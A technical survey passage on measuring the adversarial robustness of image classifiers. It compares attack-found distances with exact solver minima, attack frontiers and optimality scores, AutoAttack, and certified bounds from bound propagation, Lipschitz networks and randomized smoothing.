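Each ReLU is either on and outputs its input, or off and outputs zero. Once every ReLU's state is fixed, the label scores are linear functions of the pixel values, and the conditions for those states are linear inequalities. Finding the smallest ℓ1 or ℓ∞ change that causes an error is then a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. The size of the smallest of these changes over all on/off patterns is the exact boundary distance. But even a network with 72 ReLUs, tiny by current standards, has 2⁷² patterns (about 5 × 10²¹),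 too many to solve one by one.

Solvers avoid checking most of these by branching and bounding. To branch, the solver picks a ReLU and treats "on" and "off" as separate cases. To bound a case, it loosens the ReLUs that are still undecided. If a ReLU's input can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the solver lets the output take any value between the true one and the straight line through (l, 0) and (u, u). The loosened problem is linear and permits everything that the real one does, so its shortest change cannot be longer than the real shortest change. If it is no shorter than the change that produces an adversarial example the solver already has, the solver discards the case and all its sub-cases.

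A classifier with one input number and two ReLUs is enough to show both steps. Let the change δ lie between −1 and 1, and let the lead of the true label be

L(δ) = 1 − 2 · ReLU(δ) − 2 · ReLU(−δ − 0.2).

Suppose an attack searches to the left and finds the boundary at δ = −0.7. The solver starts from a distance of 0.7 and branches on the first ReLU.

- **On (δ ≥ 0).** The second ReLU's input is negative throughout, so it must be off. The lead is 1 − 2δ, which reaches zero at δ = 0.5. The best distance falls from 0.7 to 0.5.
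- **Off (δ ≤ 0).** The second ReLU's input ranges from −0.2 to 0.8, so its state is undecided. The straight line limits its output to 0.8 · |δ|. The lead is then at least 1 − 1.6 · |δ|, which cannot reach zero before |δ| = 0.625. That is longer than 0.5, so the solver drops this case without ever deciding the second ReLU.

The boundary distance in this example is 0.5, and the attack overestimated it by 40 per cent. A good attack also speeds up a solver, because a shorter starting distance lets the solver discard cases sooner.

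### Gaps between attacks and proven minima

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, compared the distances found by the Carlini–Wagner attack with proven minimum distances on MNIST. Their network had three layers of 24 ReLUs, about 20,000 weights and 97 per cent accuracy. They also trained a second version on PGD adversarial examples. For each of ten images and each of the nine wrong labels, they ran the attack and then searched for a smaller change with Reluplex, a solver for ReLU networks. Reluplex can only determine whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance, so they used it in a binary search that stopped when the interval was narrower than 0.001. This required 90 searches for each combination of network and norm, and many timed out.

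| Network and norm | Searches finished | Average gap, finished searches | Average gap, all 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 | 11.6% | 6.0% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 | 34.9% | 3.3% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 | 11.6% | 10.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 | 6.3% | 4.5% |

The last column, which covers all 90 searches, gives only lower limits on the true gap. When a search timed out, Carlini and colleagues counted the shortest adversarial example found so far as the solver's answer. If the solver had not yet improved on the attack, they included the gap in the average as zero. The finished searches compare the attack with a proven minimum, but they may not be typical, since a solver finishes some cases more easily than others. Carlini and colleagues disregard the row with six finished searches. The tolerance of the binary search also limits the precision of the results. An uncertainty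 of 0.001 is nearly 3 per cent of the average proven ℓ∞ distance on the ordinary network, which was 0.038.

Some errors were much larger than the averages of 6 to 12 per cent. In many cases the nearest adversarial example was 30 or 40 per cent closer than the one the attack found. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the solver's examples were 21 to 47 per cent closer. If the attack did badly on an image for one wrong label, it often did badly for others, so 90 searches on ten images give less information than 90 independent ones would. In the most extreme cases the gradient at first led away from the nearest example for most labels, and the search settled in a worse local minimum. A small step towards the proven nearest example fixed this, but an attacker does not know that direction in advance. Random steps did not help much, so random restarts are a less dependable remedy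 than they may seem.

All these distances are for a chosen wrong label, while the ordinary curve uses the smallest of the nine. The smallest distance the attack finds is at most the distance it finds for the label that is truly nearest, so the relative error for the boundary distance is no larger than the relative error for that label.

### A larger comparison

Marro and Lombardi compared attacks with exact ℓ∞ distances for more than 2,200 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and published the adversarial examples as a data set called UG100. For each image set they trained three small architectures, with about 2,000 to 80,000 weights, in three ways: ordinarily, adversarially, and adversarially with pruning and an extra loss term for the ReLUs. The CIFAR-10 networks were only 32 to 56 per cent accurate. Their low accuracy is a limited problem because Marro and Lombardi measured the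 distance to any change of prediction, which is also meaningful for misclassified images, so their data describe the margin curve.

The experiment used seven attacks: PGD and its predecessor the basic iterative method, the fast gradient sign method, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner, Brendel–Bethge, and plain random noise. For each image, the shortest change found by any attack was kept. The images were then run through MIPVerify, a solver that minimises the distance directly rather than checking whether a successful change exists within a given distance, with a two-hour limit on the main run for each image. The whole project took about 45,000 processor-core hours.

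The pool's average distance was 4.09 ± 2.02 per cent above the solver's on MNIST and 2.21 ± 1.16 per cent above on CIFAR-10. The ± figures show the spread across the nine networks for each data set, not the uncertainty of the average.

| Architecture | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| MNIST B | 3.4 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
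| MNIST C | 4.5 | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 A | 1.6 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 B | 1.4 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2.1 | 3.1 | 2.4 |

For all six architectures, the pool overestimated distances more on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one. An attack-based comparison would therefore exaggerate the benefit of the training, though only by a few per cent. Carlini and Katz's data do not show this pattern. On the 35 searches that finished for both networks, the gap was 12.3 per cent for the ordinary network and 11.2 per cent for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training increased the average distance by a factor of 4.2 when measured by the proven distances and 4.3 when measured by the attack alone.

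Suppose such errors make every distance 4 per cent too long. The estimated curve is then the true one stretched to the right, R̂(ε) = R(ε/1.04), so its height at 8/255 is the true curve's height at 7.7/255. If the true curve rises there by 6 percentage points per 1/255, the estimate is almost 2 points too low. Where the curve is flat, the same error in the distances does not change the estimate.

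Unlike Carlini and Katz, Marro and Lombardi left out every image on which MIPVerify had not proved its answer optimal. This removed an average of 11.95 per cent of images on MNIST and 16.30 per cent on CIFAR-10, ranging from none on the three CIFAR-10 C networks to 44 per cent on the ordinary CIFAR-10 B network. Every remaining comparison is with a proven minimum, but the remaining images may be the easier ones. If the pool's distances were 20 per cent too long on the missing MNIST images, for example, the overall excess would be about 6 per cent instead of 4. The CIFAR-10 C networks, where the solver finished every image, provide some evidence that the omissions made little difference, since the excess there was between 2.1 and 3.1 per cent, close to the average for that data set. However, these were also the smallest networks in the study, so the same may not be true of the others.

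Combining attacks helped more than running them for longer. On MNIST, PGD alone gave distances 11.0 per cent too long. Adding Carlini–Wagner reduced this to 8.0 per cent, and adding Brendel–Bethge reduced it further to 4.7 per cent. The fast gradient sign method and random noise added almost nothing. Marro and Lombardi also tried a faster configuration, which cut most iteration counts by a factor of ten or more and took about eight hours on a single desktop computer. The excess distance rose only to 4.65 per cent on MNIST and fell slightly, to 2.04 per cent, on CIFAR-10.

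### Can one correct for the error?

The pool's distances were closely related to the true ones. When Marro and Lombardi fitted a straight line between the two for each network, the average R² was 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10, where 1 would mean that every point lies on the line. They point out that an attack whose distances are always 10 per cent too long would be as good as an exact one for many purposes, because one could correct them. One might try to correct a large network's attack distances in the same way, using a line fitted on small networks.

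The high R² does not support applying a single correction across networks, because it measures how well each network's distances fit that network's own line, and the lines differ. Dividing all the MNIST distances by 1.0409 to remove the average excess would leave them 4.5 per cent too long on average for the adversarially trained MNIST C network and make them 2.5 per cent too short for the ordinary MNIST A network. The second error matters more than its size suggests, because an uncorrected attack distance is always an upper limit on the boundary distance and a corrected one is not. The corrected curve may therefore lie above or below the true one.

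Marro and Lombardi tested their correction only within each network, fitting it on four fifths of the images and checking it on the rest. A line through the middle of the data worked well, and very nearly half of the new images fell on each side. Lines near the extremes were less reliable. For the adversarially trained MNIST A network, a line intended to lie above 99 per cent of the true distances lay above only 90 per cent.

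The ranking of attacks, as well as the slope, can change on a larger network. DeepFool was the best single predictor of the true distance on the small CIFAR-10 networks, exceeding it by 6.1 per cent on average, yet versions of it ranked among the weakest attacks on the larger networks that Cinà and colleagues tested. An attack's error on small networks is therefore a poor guide to its error on large ones. A defence that masks gradients could increase the error further, and a line fitted to networks without such a defence cannot be used to estimate that increase. Marro and Lombardi say that their results may not hold for other data or other defended models. Their study is good evidence that a varied pool of attacks can come within a few per cent of the true distance, but it does not provide a factor for converting attack distances into true ones.

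### The attack frontier and the optimality score

Without exact distances, the best available reference is the shortest distance that anyone has found. AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues' benchmark, uses the smallest distance found by any attack in its pool as its reference for each image. The curve of these distances is the attack frontier. It is at least as close to the true curve as any single attack's curve in the pool, and usually closer than all of them, because different attacks do best on different images.

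The five inputs from the earlier examples can illustrate this. Attack 1 is the one that failed on the last input.

| Input | True distance | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (already wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3 | none | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The optimality score measures how close an attack's curve comes to the frontier. Its definition uses areas under the falling curve. Let ε_min be the size at which the frontier's robust accuracy reaches zero. This is the largest frontier distance, 3.2 in the example. Let ρ be the accuracy on unchanged inputs. Then

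score = (ρ · ε_min − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ · ε_min − area under the frontier),

with both areas running from 0 to ε_min. (Cinà and colleagues print ρ(ε_min), which would be zero, but their explanation makes clear that they mean the accuracy on unchanged inputs.)

The areas have a simple meaning. An input with attack distance d counts as robust at every ε below d. It therefore contributes d to the area, or ε_min if d is larger or the attack failed, divided by the number of inputs. Inputs that the classifier already gets wrong contribute nothing. The area under the attack's curve is thus ρ · m, where m is the mean attack distance over the correctly classified inputs, with every distance capped at ε_min. In the same way, the area under the frontier is ρ · m*, where m* is the mean frontier distance. The accuracy ρ cancels, which leaves

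score = (ε_min − m) / (ε_min − m*).

In the example, m* is 1.4. Attack 1 has a capped mean of 1.45 and scores 1.75/1.8, or 97.2 per cent. Attack 2 has a mean of 1.475 and scores 95.8 per cent. Attack 1 scores higher even though it failed on input 5. The cap replaces that failure with a distance of 3.2, which equals the frontier's distance for that input, so the failure does not lower the score. In general, failures on the most robust images hardly affect the score.

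Scores close to 100 per cent are also less impressive than they sound. If the attack's mean distance exceeds the frontier's by a fraction e, and ε_min is k times the mean frontier distance, the formula becomes

score = 1 − e / (k − 1), so e = (k − 1)(1 − score).

| Score | Distances too long by, k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| 99% | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 93% | 7% | 21% | 63% |

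With ε_min at four times the mean, a score of 99 per cent means that distances are on average 3 per cent longer than the frontier's. The multiple k depends on one image, the one with the largest frontier distance. A single unusually robust image in the test set can raise every attack's score towards 100 per cent without shortening any distance. Readers need m and m* as well as the score to work out the error in the distances.

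Cinà and colleagues averaged each attack's score over five CIFAR-10 networks and, separately, over four ImageNet networks. The best averages on CIFAR-10 were 93.2 per cent for ℓ1, 92.9 per cent for ℓ2 and 97.6 per cent for ℓ∞. On ImageNet they were at least 98 per cent in all three norms. No attack reached 100 per cent on either data set, so each missed some shorter changes that other attacks in the pool had found.

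The ImageNet scores may be higher partly because fewer attacks defined the frontier. To save computation, Cinà and colleagues dropped many implementations that had done poorly on CIFAR-10. The ℓ2 frontier came from 42 implementations on CIFAR-10 but only nine on ImageNet. Removing implementations either leaves the frontier unchanged or moves it further from the true curve, and if it moves, the remaining attacks look closer to optimal.

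### Dividing a limited number of queries

Computing one ℓ2 frontier distance can take 84,000 queries, with 42 implementations using 2,000 each. Scionis and colleagues looked for a combination of attacks that needs fewer queries and finds distances almost as small. Their pool consisted of seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN, DDN and their own APGDmin. They added random restarts, where the attack allowed them, and runs steered towards one of the nine most likely wrong labels. A steered run still counts any error it finds. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries, and they recorded its best distance throughout to see what it would have achieved with fewer.

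They built the combination greedily:

1. Start with no queries for any attack.
2. For each attack, consider raising its allowance to each higher level, in steps of 100 queries. Compute how much this raises the average optimality score over the networks used for building, and divide the gain by the number of extra queries.
3. Make the raise with the largest gain per query.
4. Repeat until the total budget is used up or no raise improves the score.

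They stored the resulting combinations at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per input. The larger combinations extend the smaller ones, so a user can start with 4,000 queries and continue the same evaluation later. The allocations differ by norm. For ℓ∞, the 4,000-query combination gives 800 queries to a single run of FMN and the rest to APGDmin with two different loss functions. For ℓ2, half of the 12,000 queries go to PDGD, a primal-dual method, mostly to its restarts and steered runs. A greedy procedure may not find the best division, but trying every division would take far too long.

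Scionis and colleagues used 30 networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images per network and norm. They built the combinations on 17 networks and kept 13 for testing. The average scores on the two groups never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points, so the allocations were not specific to the networks used to build them. However, almost all the networks in both groups came from the same literature on defended image classifiers, and a defence that works in a new way could need a different allocation.

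### The comparison with AutoAttack

The natural competitor is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, uses it for its rankings. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, and two of them are versions of APGD. One uses the standard cross-entropy loss. The other uses the true label's lead over the highest other score, divided by a measure of the scores' spread, which keeps the gradient useful when a network's scores are very large. The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary, looks for the smallest change that alters the network's prediction. The fourth, Square, changes square patches of the picture at random and needs no gradients.

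The number of queries AutoAttack makes depends on the network, because it stops attacking an image once the network misclassifies it. On the 13 test networks, the average at the leaderboard's ε ranged from 192 queries per image for a network with no robustness to about 7,000 for a highly robust one. AutoAttack has no setting for a smaller or larger query budget.

The table shows averages for the 13 test networks, with AutoAttack's score computed from the ten-point interpolated curve described earlier. In the last two columns, a positive difference means the combined attacks found more errors than AutoAttack at the leaderboard's ε.

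| Norm | AutoAttack's score | Score with 4,000 queries | Score with 12,000 queries | Networks where 12,000 queries match or beat AutoAttack's score | Networks where they match or beat it at the leaderboard's ε | Average difference at that ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | +0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | +1.5 points |
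| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

The combined attacks' advantage over AutoAttack is clearest for ℓ2, where they had a better average score even with 4,000 queries. For ℓ1, they needed more than 4,000 queries to do better. For ℓ∞, the two methods are nearly equal over the whole curve, and AutoAttack is slightly better on average at the leaderboard's ε. Its largest lead there was 0.9 points, on an ImageNet network. With 1,000 images, this means that AutoAttack found errors within ε on at least nine images where the combined attacks did not. Scionis and colleagues note that comparing the methods at a fixed ε favors AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed for that purpose, while the allocation used in the combined attacks is designed for the whole curve.

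Interpolating between ten points makes the scores for whole curves less certain. A straight line between two measured points lies above the true curve where the curve is convex, which makes AutoAttack seem weaker than it is, and below it where the curve is concave, which makes AutoAttack seem stronger. This error is probably too small to explain the ℓ2 difference of 2.4 points, but it might explain the ℓ∞ difference of 0.3 points. The figures at the leaderboard's ε are unaffected because that ε was one of the ten measured points.

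However, the ten runs give AutoAttack a lot of computation. Judging by the average query counts, an image that survives all four attacks takes nearly 10,000 queries in a single run. Tracing a robust network's curve with AutoAttack can therefore take tens of thousands of queries per image, compared with at most 12,000 for the combined attacks. On this evidence, the combined attacks are the better choice for a whole curve. For one ℓ∞ value at a standard ε, AutoAttack is still at least as good, and keeping the shorter distance from the two methods is better than relying on either alone.

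### Errors that a whole pool shares

The optimality score measures each attack against the best of the pool, so it cannot reveal an error that all of them share. Suppose every attack in a pool returns distances twice as long as the true ones. Then m, m* and ε_min all double, the factor of two cancels from the formula, and every score stays the same. An attack that always returns the pool's best distance scores 100 per cent, however far that distance is from the true one.

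In the UG100 data, the distances found by the pool of seven attacks on the adversarially trained MNIST C network were 8.8 per cent too long, even though the pool would by definition score 100 per cent against its own frontier. Marro and Lombardi could not have detected this error from the attack results alone, and found it only because the network was small enough to check with a solver.

Shared errors are likely to be larger when the attacks are similar. For example, a defence that masks its gradients can make every attack in Scionis and colleagues' pool fail. An image can have a similar but weaker effect if its gradient leads away from the nearest adversarial example, as in the worst cases that Carlini and Katz found. Running similar attacks with more queries and restarts may raise the score towards 100 per cent without removing these errors.

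Adding a different kind of attack is a better test. If a gradient-free search finds shorter changes than the frontier, the pool has a weakness. If it finds none, that gives the frontier some support, but the true distances could still be shorter. Only a proof that no change below some size causes an error can limit how much shorter they could be.

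## Certified bounds on the curve

A successful attack shows that an error exists within some distance of an input. A certificate is a proof of the opposite kind: no change smaller than a stated size, the certified radius, can cause an error. Write C(x, y) for the certified radius, and set it to zero if the classifier already gets x wrong. The nearest error cannot lie inside a region that a proof has shown to be free of errors, so

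C(x, y) ≤ D(x, y) ≤ A(x, y).

Putting C in place of D gives the certified curve,

R̄(ε) = share of inputs with C(x, y) ≤ ε.

An input whose boundary distance is at most ε also has a certified radius of at most ε. R̄ therefore counts every input that R counts, and possibly more, so the certified curve lies on or above the true one. Most papers report certified accuracy, 1 − R̄(ε), the share of inputs that are correctly classified and provably robust at ε.

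### The enclosing interval

Suppose an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 inputs at one value of ε. A verifier, a program that tries to prove that an input has no error within ε, certifies 35, and the other 25 remain undecided. At least 40 inputs have an error within ε and at least 35 have none, so R(ε) on this sample lies between 0.40 and 0.65. For each undecided input, either a better attack would break it or a better verifier would certify it. These results don't determine which, so there is no reason to prefer the middle of the interval. On a small network, an exact solver could settle the remaining cases.

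The interval applies only to those 100 inputs. If they are a random sample from a larger population, sampling error widens the interval, and the 95 per cent limits for the population's R(ε) are about 0.30 and 0.74. Testing more inputs reduces the sampling error but not the share of undecided inputs.

The attack and the proof must use the same network, norm, inputs and definition of an error. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certifiable networks, that a certificate by their definition shows a prediction to be stable, not correct. A confidently misclassified input can have a large stable region around it and must still count as an error. An attack has to respect pixel limits, but a verifier may ignore them, because a proof that also covers impossible images is still valid for the possible ones. If an attack breaks a certified input, at least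 one of the two programs is faulty.

### Bound propagation and branching

To certify an input at ε, a verifier must show that the true label's score stays above every other label's under every allowed change. Bound propagation does this by passing the whole set of changes through the network layer by layer, keeping a range at each unit that is guaranteed to contain the unit's value. *Interval* bound propagation, which *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes as needing the least computation of these methods, records only the lowest and highest possible values.

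We illustrate the steps at ε = 0.4 with the two-ReLU network used earlier to explain exact solvers. Its lead is L(δ) = 1 − 2 · ReLU(δ) − 2 · ReLU(−δ − 0.2), and its boundary distance is 0.5.

1. The first ReLU's input ranges from −0.4 to 0.4, so its output ranges from 0 to 0.4.
2. The second ReLU's input ranges from −0.6 to 0.2, so its output ranges from 0 to 0.2.
3. The lead is at least 1 − 2 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.2 = −0.2.

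The bound is negative, so there is no certificate, although the actual lead never falls below 0.2. The calculation assumes both ReLUs can reach their maximum at the same δ, but the first does so at δ = 0.4 and the second at δ = −0.4. For ε between 0.2 and 0.5 the bound is 1.4 − 4ε, which gives a certified radius of 0.35.

Branching on the sign of δ, as in the exact solver, removes this slack. At most one ReLU is on in each case, so the lead is at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 when δ ≥ 0 and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 when δ ≤ 0. This certifies the input at ε = 0.4, and the same split certifies it at any ε below 0.5.

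Another remedy is to keep straight-line bounds instead of plain ranges. At ε = 0.4, the first output is at most 0.5δ + 0.2 and the second is at most 0.1 − 0.25δ. Their sum is largest at δ = 0.4, where it equals 0.4, so the lead is at least 0.2. This bound is exact without any branching, which is rare in a real network. Current verifiers such as α,β-CROWN therefore combine straight-line bounds with branching. They are exact given unlimited time, but leave some inputs undecided under a time limit.

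Each verification run checks only one value of ε, so finding an input's certified radius requires bisection. For a handwritten digit, each run must also rule out all nine wrong labels.

### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz constant K limits how fast a function can change. Moving the input by a distance r moves the output by at most K · r. Suppose a network's list of scores has constant K under ℓ2. The lead is a difference of two scores, and it changes most when one falls and the other rises by the same amount, in which case it changes by √2 times the length of the change in the list. The lead therefore stays positive under every change shorter than

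C(x, y) = L(x) / (√2 · K).

For a general ℓp norm with dual index q, the theorem that Brau and colleagues present replaces √2 with the q-th root of 2. With a lead of 1.2 and K = 1, the ℓ2 radius is 0.85. The formula doesn't require choosing ε, so once K is known, a single forward pass over the test set gives the entire certified curve.

A small valid K is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of the layers always gives a valid one. Under ℓ2, the constant for a layer of weights is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector, and for ReLUs it is 1. In the two-ReLU network, the first layer has weights 1 and −1 and a constant of √2, and the second has weights −2 and −2 and a constant of 2√2, so the product is 4. This network outputs the lead itself, so the factor √2 does not apply and the certified radius is 1/4, worse than interval bounds give. But the lead's slope is never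 steeper than 2, so K = 2 is also valid and would give 0.5, the exact boundary distance. The product is too large because the first layer moves the two units in opposite directions, while the second responds most when they move together. Such mismatches multiply with depth, and for an ordinary deep network the resulting radius is usually tiny.

Researchers therefore build networks from layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs, mostly using orthogonal matrices, which preserve length. The Lipschitz constant of the whole network is then at most 1, and training can focus on enlarging the lead. These networks cannot use the standard attention layer, the core of transformers, because it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

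The largest certified networks belong to this family. Most earlier Lipschitz systems had at most 32 million parameters, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained networks with one to two billion on ImageNet. Their design uses no attention or convolutions. Orthogonal matrices mix the features at each position, and shifting some features one place horizontally or vertically mixes neighbouring positions without changing their ℓ2 norm. Certified accuracy improved on earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8 per cent for image changes with an ℓ2 size of 1. Spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of that size alters each colour value by about two thirds of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. The certificates hold only for networks built in this way.

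### How wide the interval is in practice

Verifiers based on bound propagation work best on networks trained with them in mind. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained convolutional networks with seven layers on a loss with two parts. One part penalises poor interval bounds. The other makes the network, when it sees attacked images, imitate the outputs of an adversarially trained "teacher" of the same design. They then ran AutoAttack and α,β-CROWN under ℓ∞. Converted from accuracies to error shares, their results give these intervals:

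| Data set and ε | R(0) | R(ε) at least | R(ε) at most | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.75% | 1.45% | 1.47% | 0.02 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15% | 5.36% | 6.02% | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 20.79% | 31.61% | 34.92% | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46.31% | 63.31% | 64.16% | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 59.94% | 68.86% | 71.81% | 2.95 |

TinyImageNet is a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes. The intervals are narrow, but each row is for a separately trained network, so the two CIFAR-10 rows are points on different curves.

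The narrow intervals come with a loss of accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the teacher misclassifies 26 per cent of unaltered images and the student 46 per cent. Under AutoAttack, the teacher's error rises to 58 per cent and the student's to 63 per cent. But α,β-CROWN certified none of the first ten images for any of the teachers within 1,000 seconds, and Melis and colleagues put the teachers' certified accuracy at roughly zero. Ten images are weak evidence for that, because even if a quarter of all images were certifiable, ten failures in a row would happen about 6 per cent of the time. If the estimate is right, the teacher's R(8/255) could be anywhere between 58 and 100 per cent, so we can't tell whether it is more or less robust than the student.

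The width also depends on the training method. With the same teacher and settings, Melis and colleagues trained networks by a competing method that imitates the teacher's internal features instead of its outputs. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the interval was 10.2 points wide for the competing method and 3.2 for their own, even though AutoAttack found slightly fewer errors in the competing method's networks. They concede that further tuning might have helped the competing method. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified results can differ a great deal even between networks that differ only in their random training seed.

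A wide interval may be due more to the verifier than to the network. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines verifiers. It counts an input as certified if any verifier in the set certifies it, since one valid proof is enough. This is the counterpart of the attack frontier, but it uses the largest certified radius for each input instead of the smallest attack distance. To save time, the faster verifier runs first, and the slower one runs only on the inputs still uncertified.

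They tested two MNIST networks with one hidden layer of 500 ReLUs under ℓ∞. One network had been trained with the LP bound and the other with a penalty on its gradients. The verifier that needs less computation solves a linear program (LP). The other solves a semidefinite program (SDP), which also constrains products of the units' values and usually gives tighter bounds. At ε = 0.1, the LP verifier certified 82 per cent of images for the LP-trained network but only 42 per cent for the gradient-penalised one. For the gradient-penalised network, the SDP verifier certified 88 per cent of images and PGD succeeded on 10 per cent. Its R(0.1) therefore lies between 10 and 12 per cent, whereas the LP verifier alone would have given an upper bound of 58 per cent.

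| ε | Gradient-penalty network: R(ε) between | LP-trained network: R(ε) between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% and 12% | 12% and 12% |
| 0.15 | 16% and 16% | 12% and 16% |
| 0.20 | 28% and 32% | 16% and 18% |
| 0.25 | 58% and 64% | 22% and 22% |

Here each column follows one network, so it outlines a curve. An attack that succeeds at one ε also succeeds at every larger ε, and a proof of robustness at one ε also holds at every smaller ε. Between two tested sizes, the lower bound is therefore the one found at the smaller size, and the upper bound is the one found at the larger size. For the gradient-penalty network, R(0.22) could be anything from 28 to 64 per cent, so the steep part of a curve needs a finer grid of tested sizes.

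There are reasons to be careful with these figures. All the percentages are even numbers, as they would be with 50 test images. In a sample of that size, an error share of 12 per cent has 95 per cent limits of about 5 and 24 per cent, which is far wider than any interval in the table. The paper also lists the same SDP results for both networks at all four sizes, with run times that agree to a hundredth of a minute. Two different networks would hardly produce this, so one set may be a copy of the other. If we disregard the SDP results for the LP-trained network, its upper limits become 18, 20, 22 and 22 per cent. (The introduction also puts the ceiling on robust accuracy for the gradient-penalty network at 48 per cent in what appears to be the ε = 0.25 case, whereas the PGD results imply 42.)

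Verification is slow for such small networks. At ε = 0.1, the SDP verifier averaged 329 minutes per image for the gradient-penalty network on a six-core processor. Running the LP verifier first reduced this to 191 minutes, and starting with simplified versions of the SDP and skipping unhelpful constraints reduced it to 111.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with a network of any design, but it certifies a different classifier. From a classifier f and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, it builds a new classifier g, whose output at x is the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of x. A small change to x moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot swing the vote by much. In the version that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019, if the winning label has a share p of the vote above one half, no ℓ2 change shorter than

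σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the output of g, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.32.

For a deep network, p has to be estimated from a finite number of votes, so the certificate uses a lower confidence limit on p. Even if 200 noisy copies all receive the same label, the lower limit at 99.9 per cent confidence is only 0.966, which gives a radius of 0.46. A unanimous vote of 100,000 raises the radius to 0.95. Each certificate also has a small chance of being false. At 99.9 per cent confidence, a test on 10,000 images could produce up to ten false certificates on average.

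These radii apply to g, not to f. Suppose f gives a wrong label in a tiny region 0.01 away from x. Noisy copies of x almost never land there, so g can have a certified radius of 0.32 at x while f's boundary distance is only 0.01. Pairing the certified curve of g with an attack on f would then give a "lower limit" 32 times the true distance. An enclosing interval for g requires an attack on g itself, with the noise and the vote included.

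Attack results and certificates may fail to bracket R even when they apply to the same classifier. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) attacked a smoothed network-traffic classifier with changes that PGD found on a substitute model. Robustness under attack exceeded certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 points on one data set, and the paper attributes the large difference to its use of only 200 votes. However, the attacks were limited in the ℓ∞ norm and the certificates in the ℓ2 norm. The paper also measured robustness under attack only on inputs that the classifier got right before the attack, but measured certified accuracy on all inputs. It fairly calls the test a consistency check, but the two numbers do not bracket R at any ε.

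### Estimates that are neither bound

When a proof takes too much computation, one can try to estimate the Lipschitz constant near an input instead. CLEVER (Weng et al., 2018) samples batches of random points around the input, computes the gradient of the lead at each point and keeps the steepest slope in each batch. By extreme value theory, these maxima should follow a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end. CLEVER fits this distribution, uses its upper end as the Lipschitz constant and divides the lead by that constant to get a score. If the constant were right, the score would be a certified radius. But random points can miss a steep region, which makes the constant too small and the score too large, so the score may be smaller or larger than the boundary distance.

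Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tried to bound the distance to the decision boundary from above with attacks and from below with CLEVER. They used three CIFAR-10 networks: one trained normally, one trained with random noise and other random alterations, and one trained adversarially. For the upper bound, they took small PGD steps until the label changed, ran a second attack suited to the norm, and kept the shorter distance. The table gives results for 500 images with CLEVER's most thorough setting, 500 batches of 1,024 points.

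| Network and norm | Mean attack distance | Mean CLEVER score | Scores above the attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ2 | 0.146 | 0.090 | 15% |
| Noise-trained, ℓ2 | 0.305 | 0.161 | 17% |
| Noise-trained, ℓ∞ | 0.0102 | 0.0128 | 54% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 | 1.778 | 0.402 | 14% |

A score above the attack distance is certainly too high, because the attack found an error at a smaller distance. The last column is therefore a minimum, since it misses scores between the true distance and the attack distance. For the noise-trained network under ℓ∞, even the average score was above the average attack distance. Under ℓ1, many scores were zero, which can't be too high but gives no information about robustness. The ℓ2 scores took about 19 hours to compute for the ordinary network and 32 for the noise-trained one.

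Siedel and colleagues concluded that the certification method, CLEVER, fell short of expectations. They acknowledge that CLEVER gives no guarantee, so their result is not evidence against certificates. For a reliable lower limit, they recommend verification methods with guarantees. They suspect that the noise-trained network did badly because its training had made it robust to random changes, the kind that CLEVER samples.

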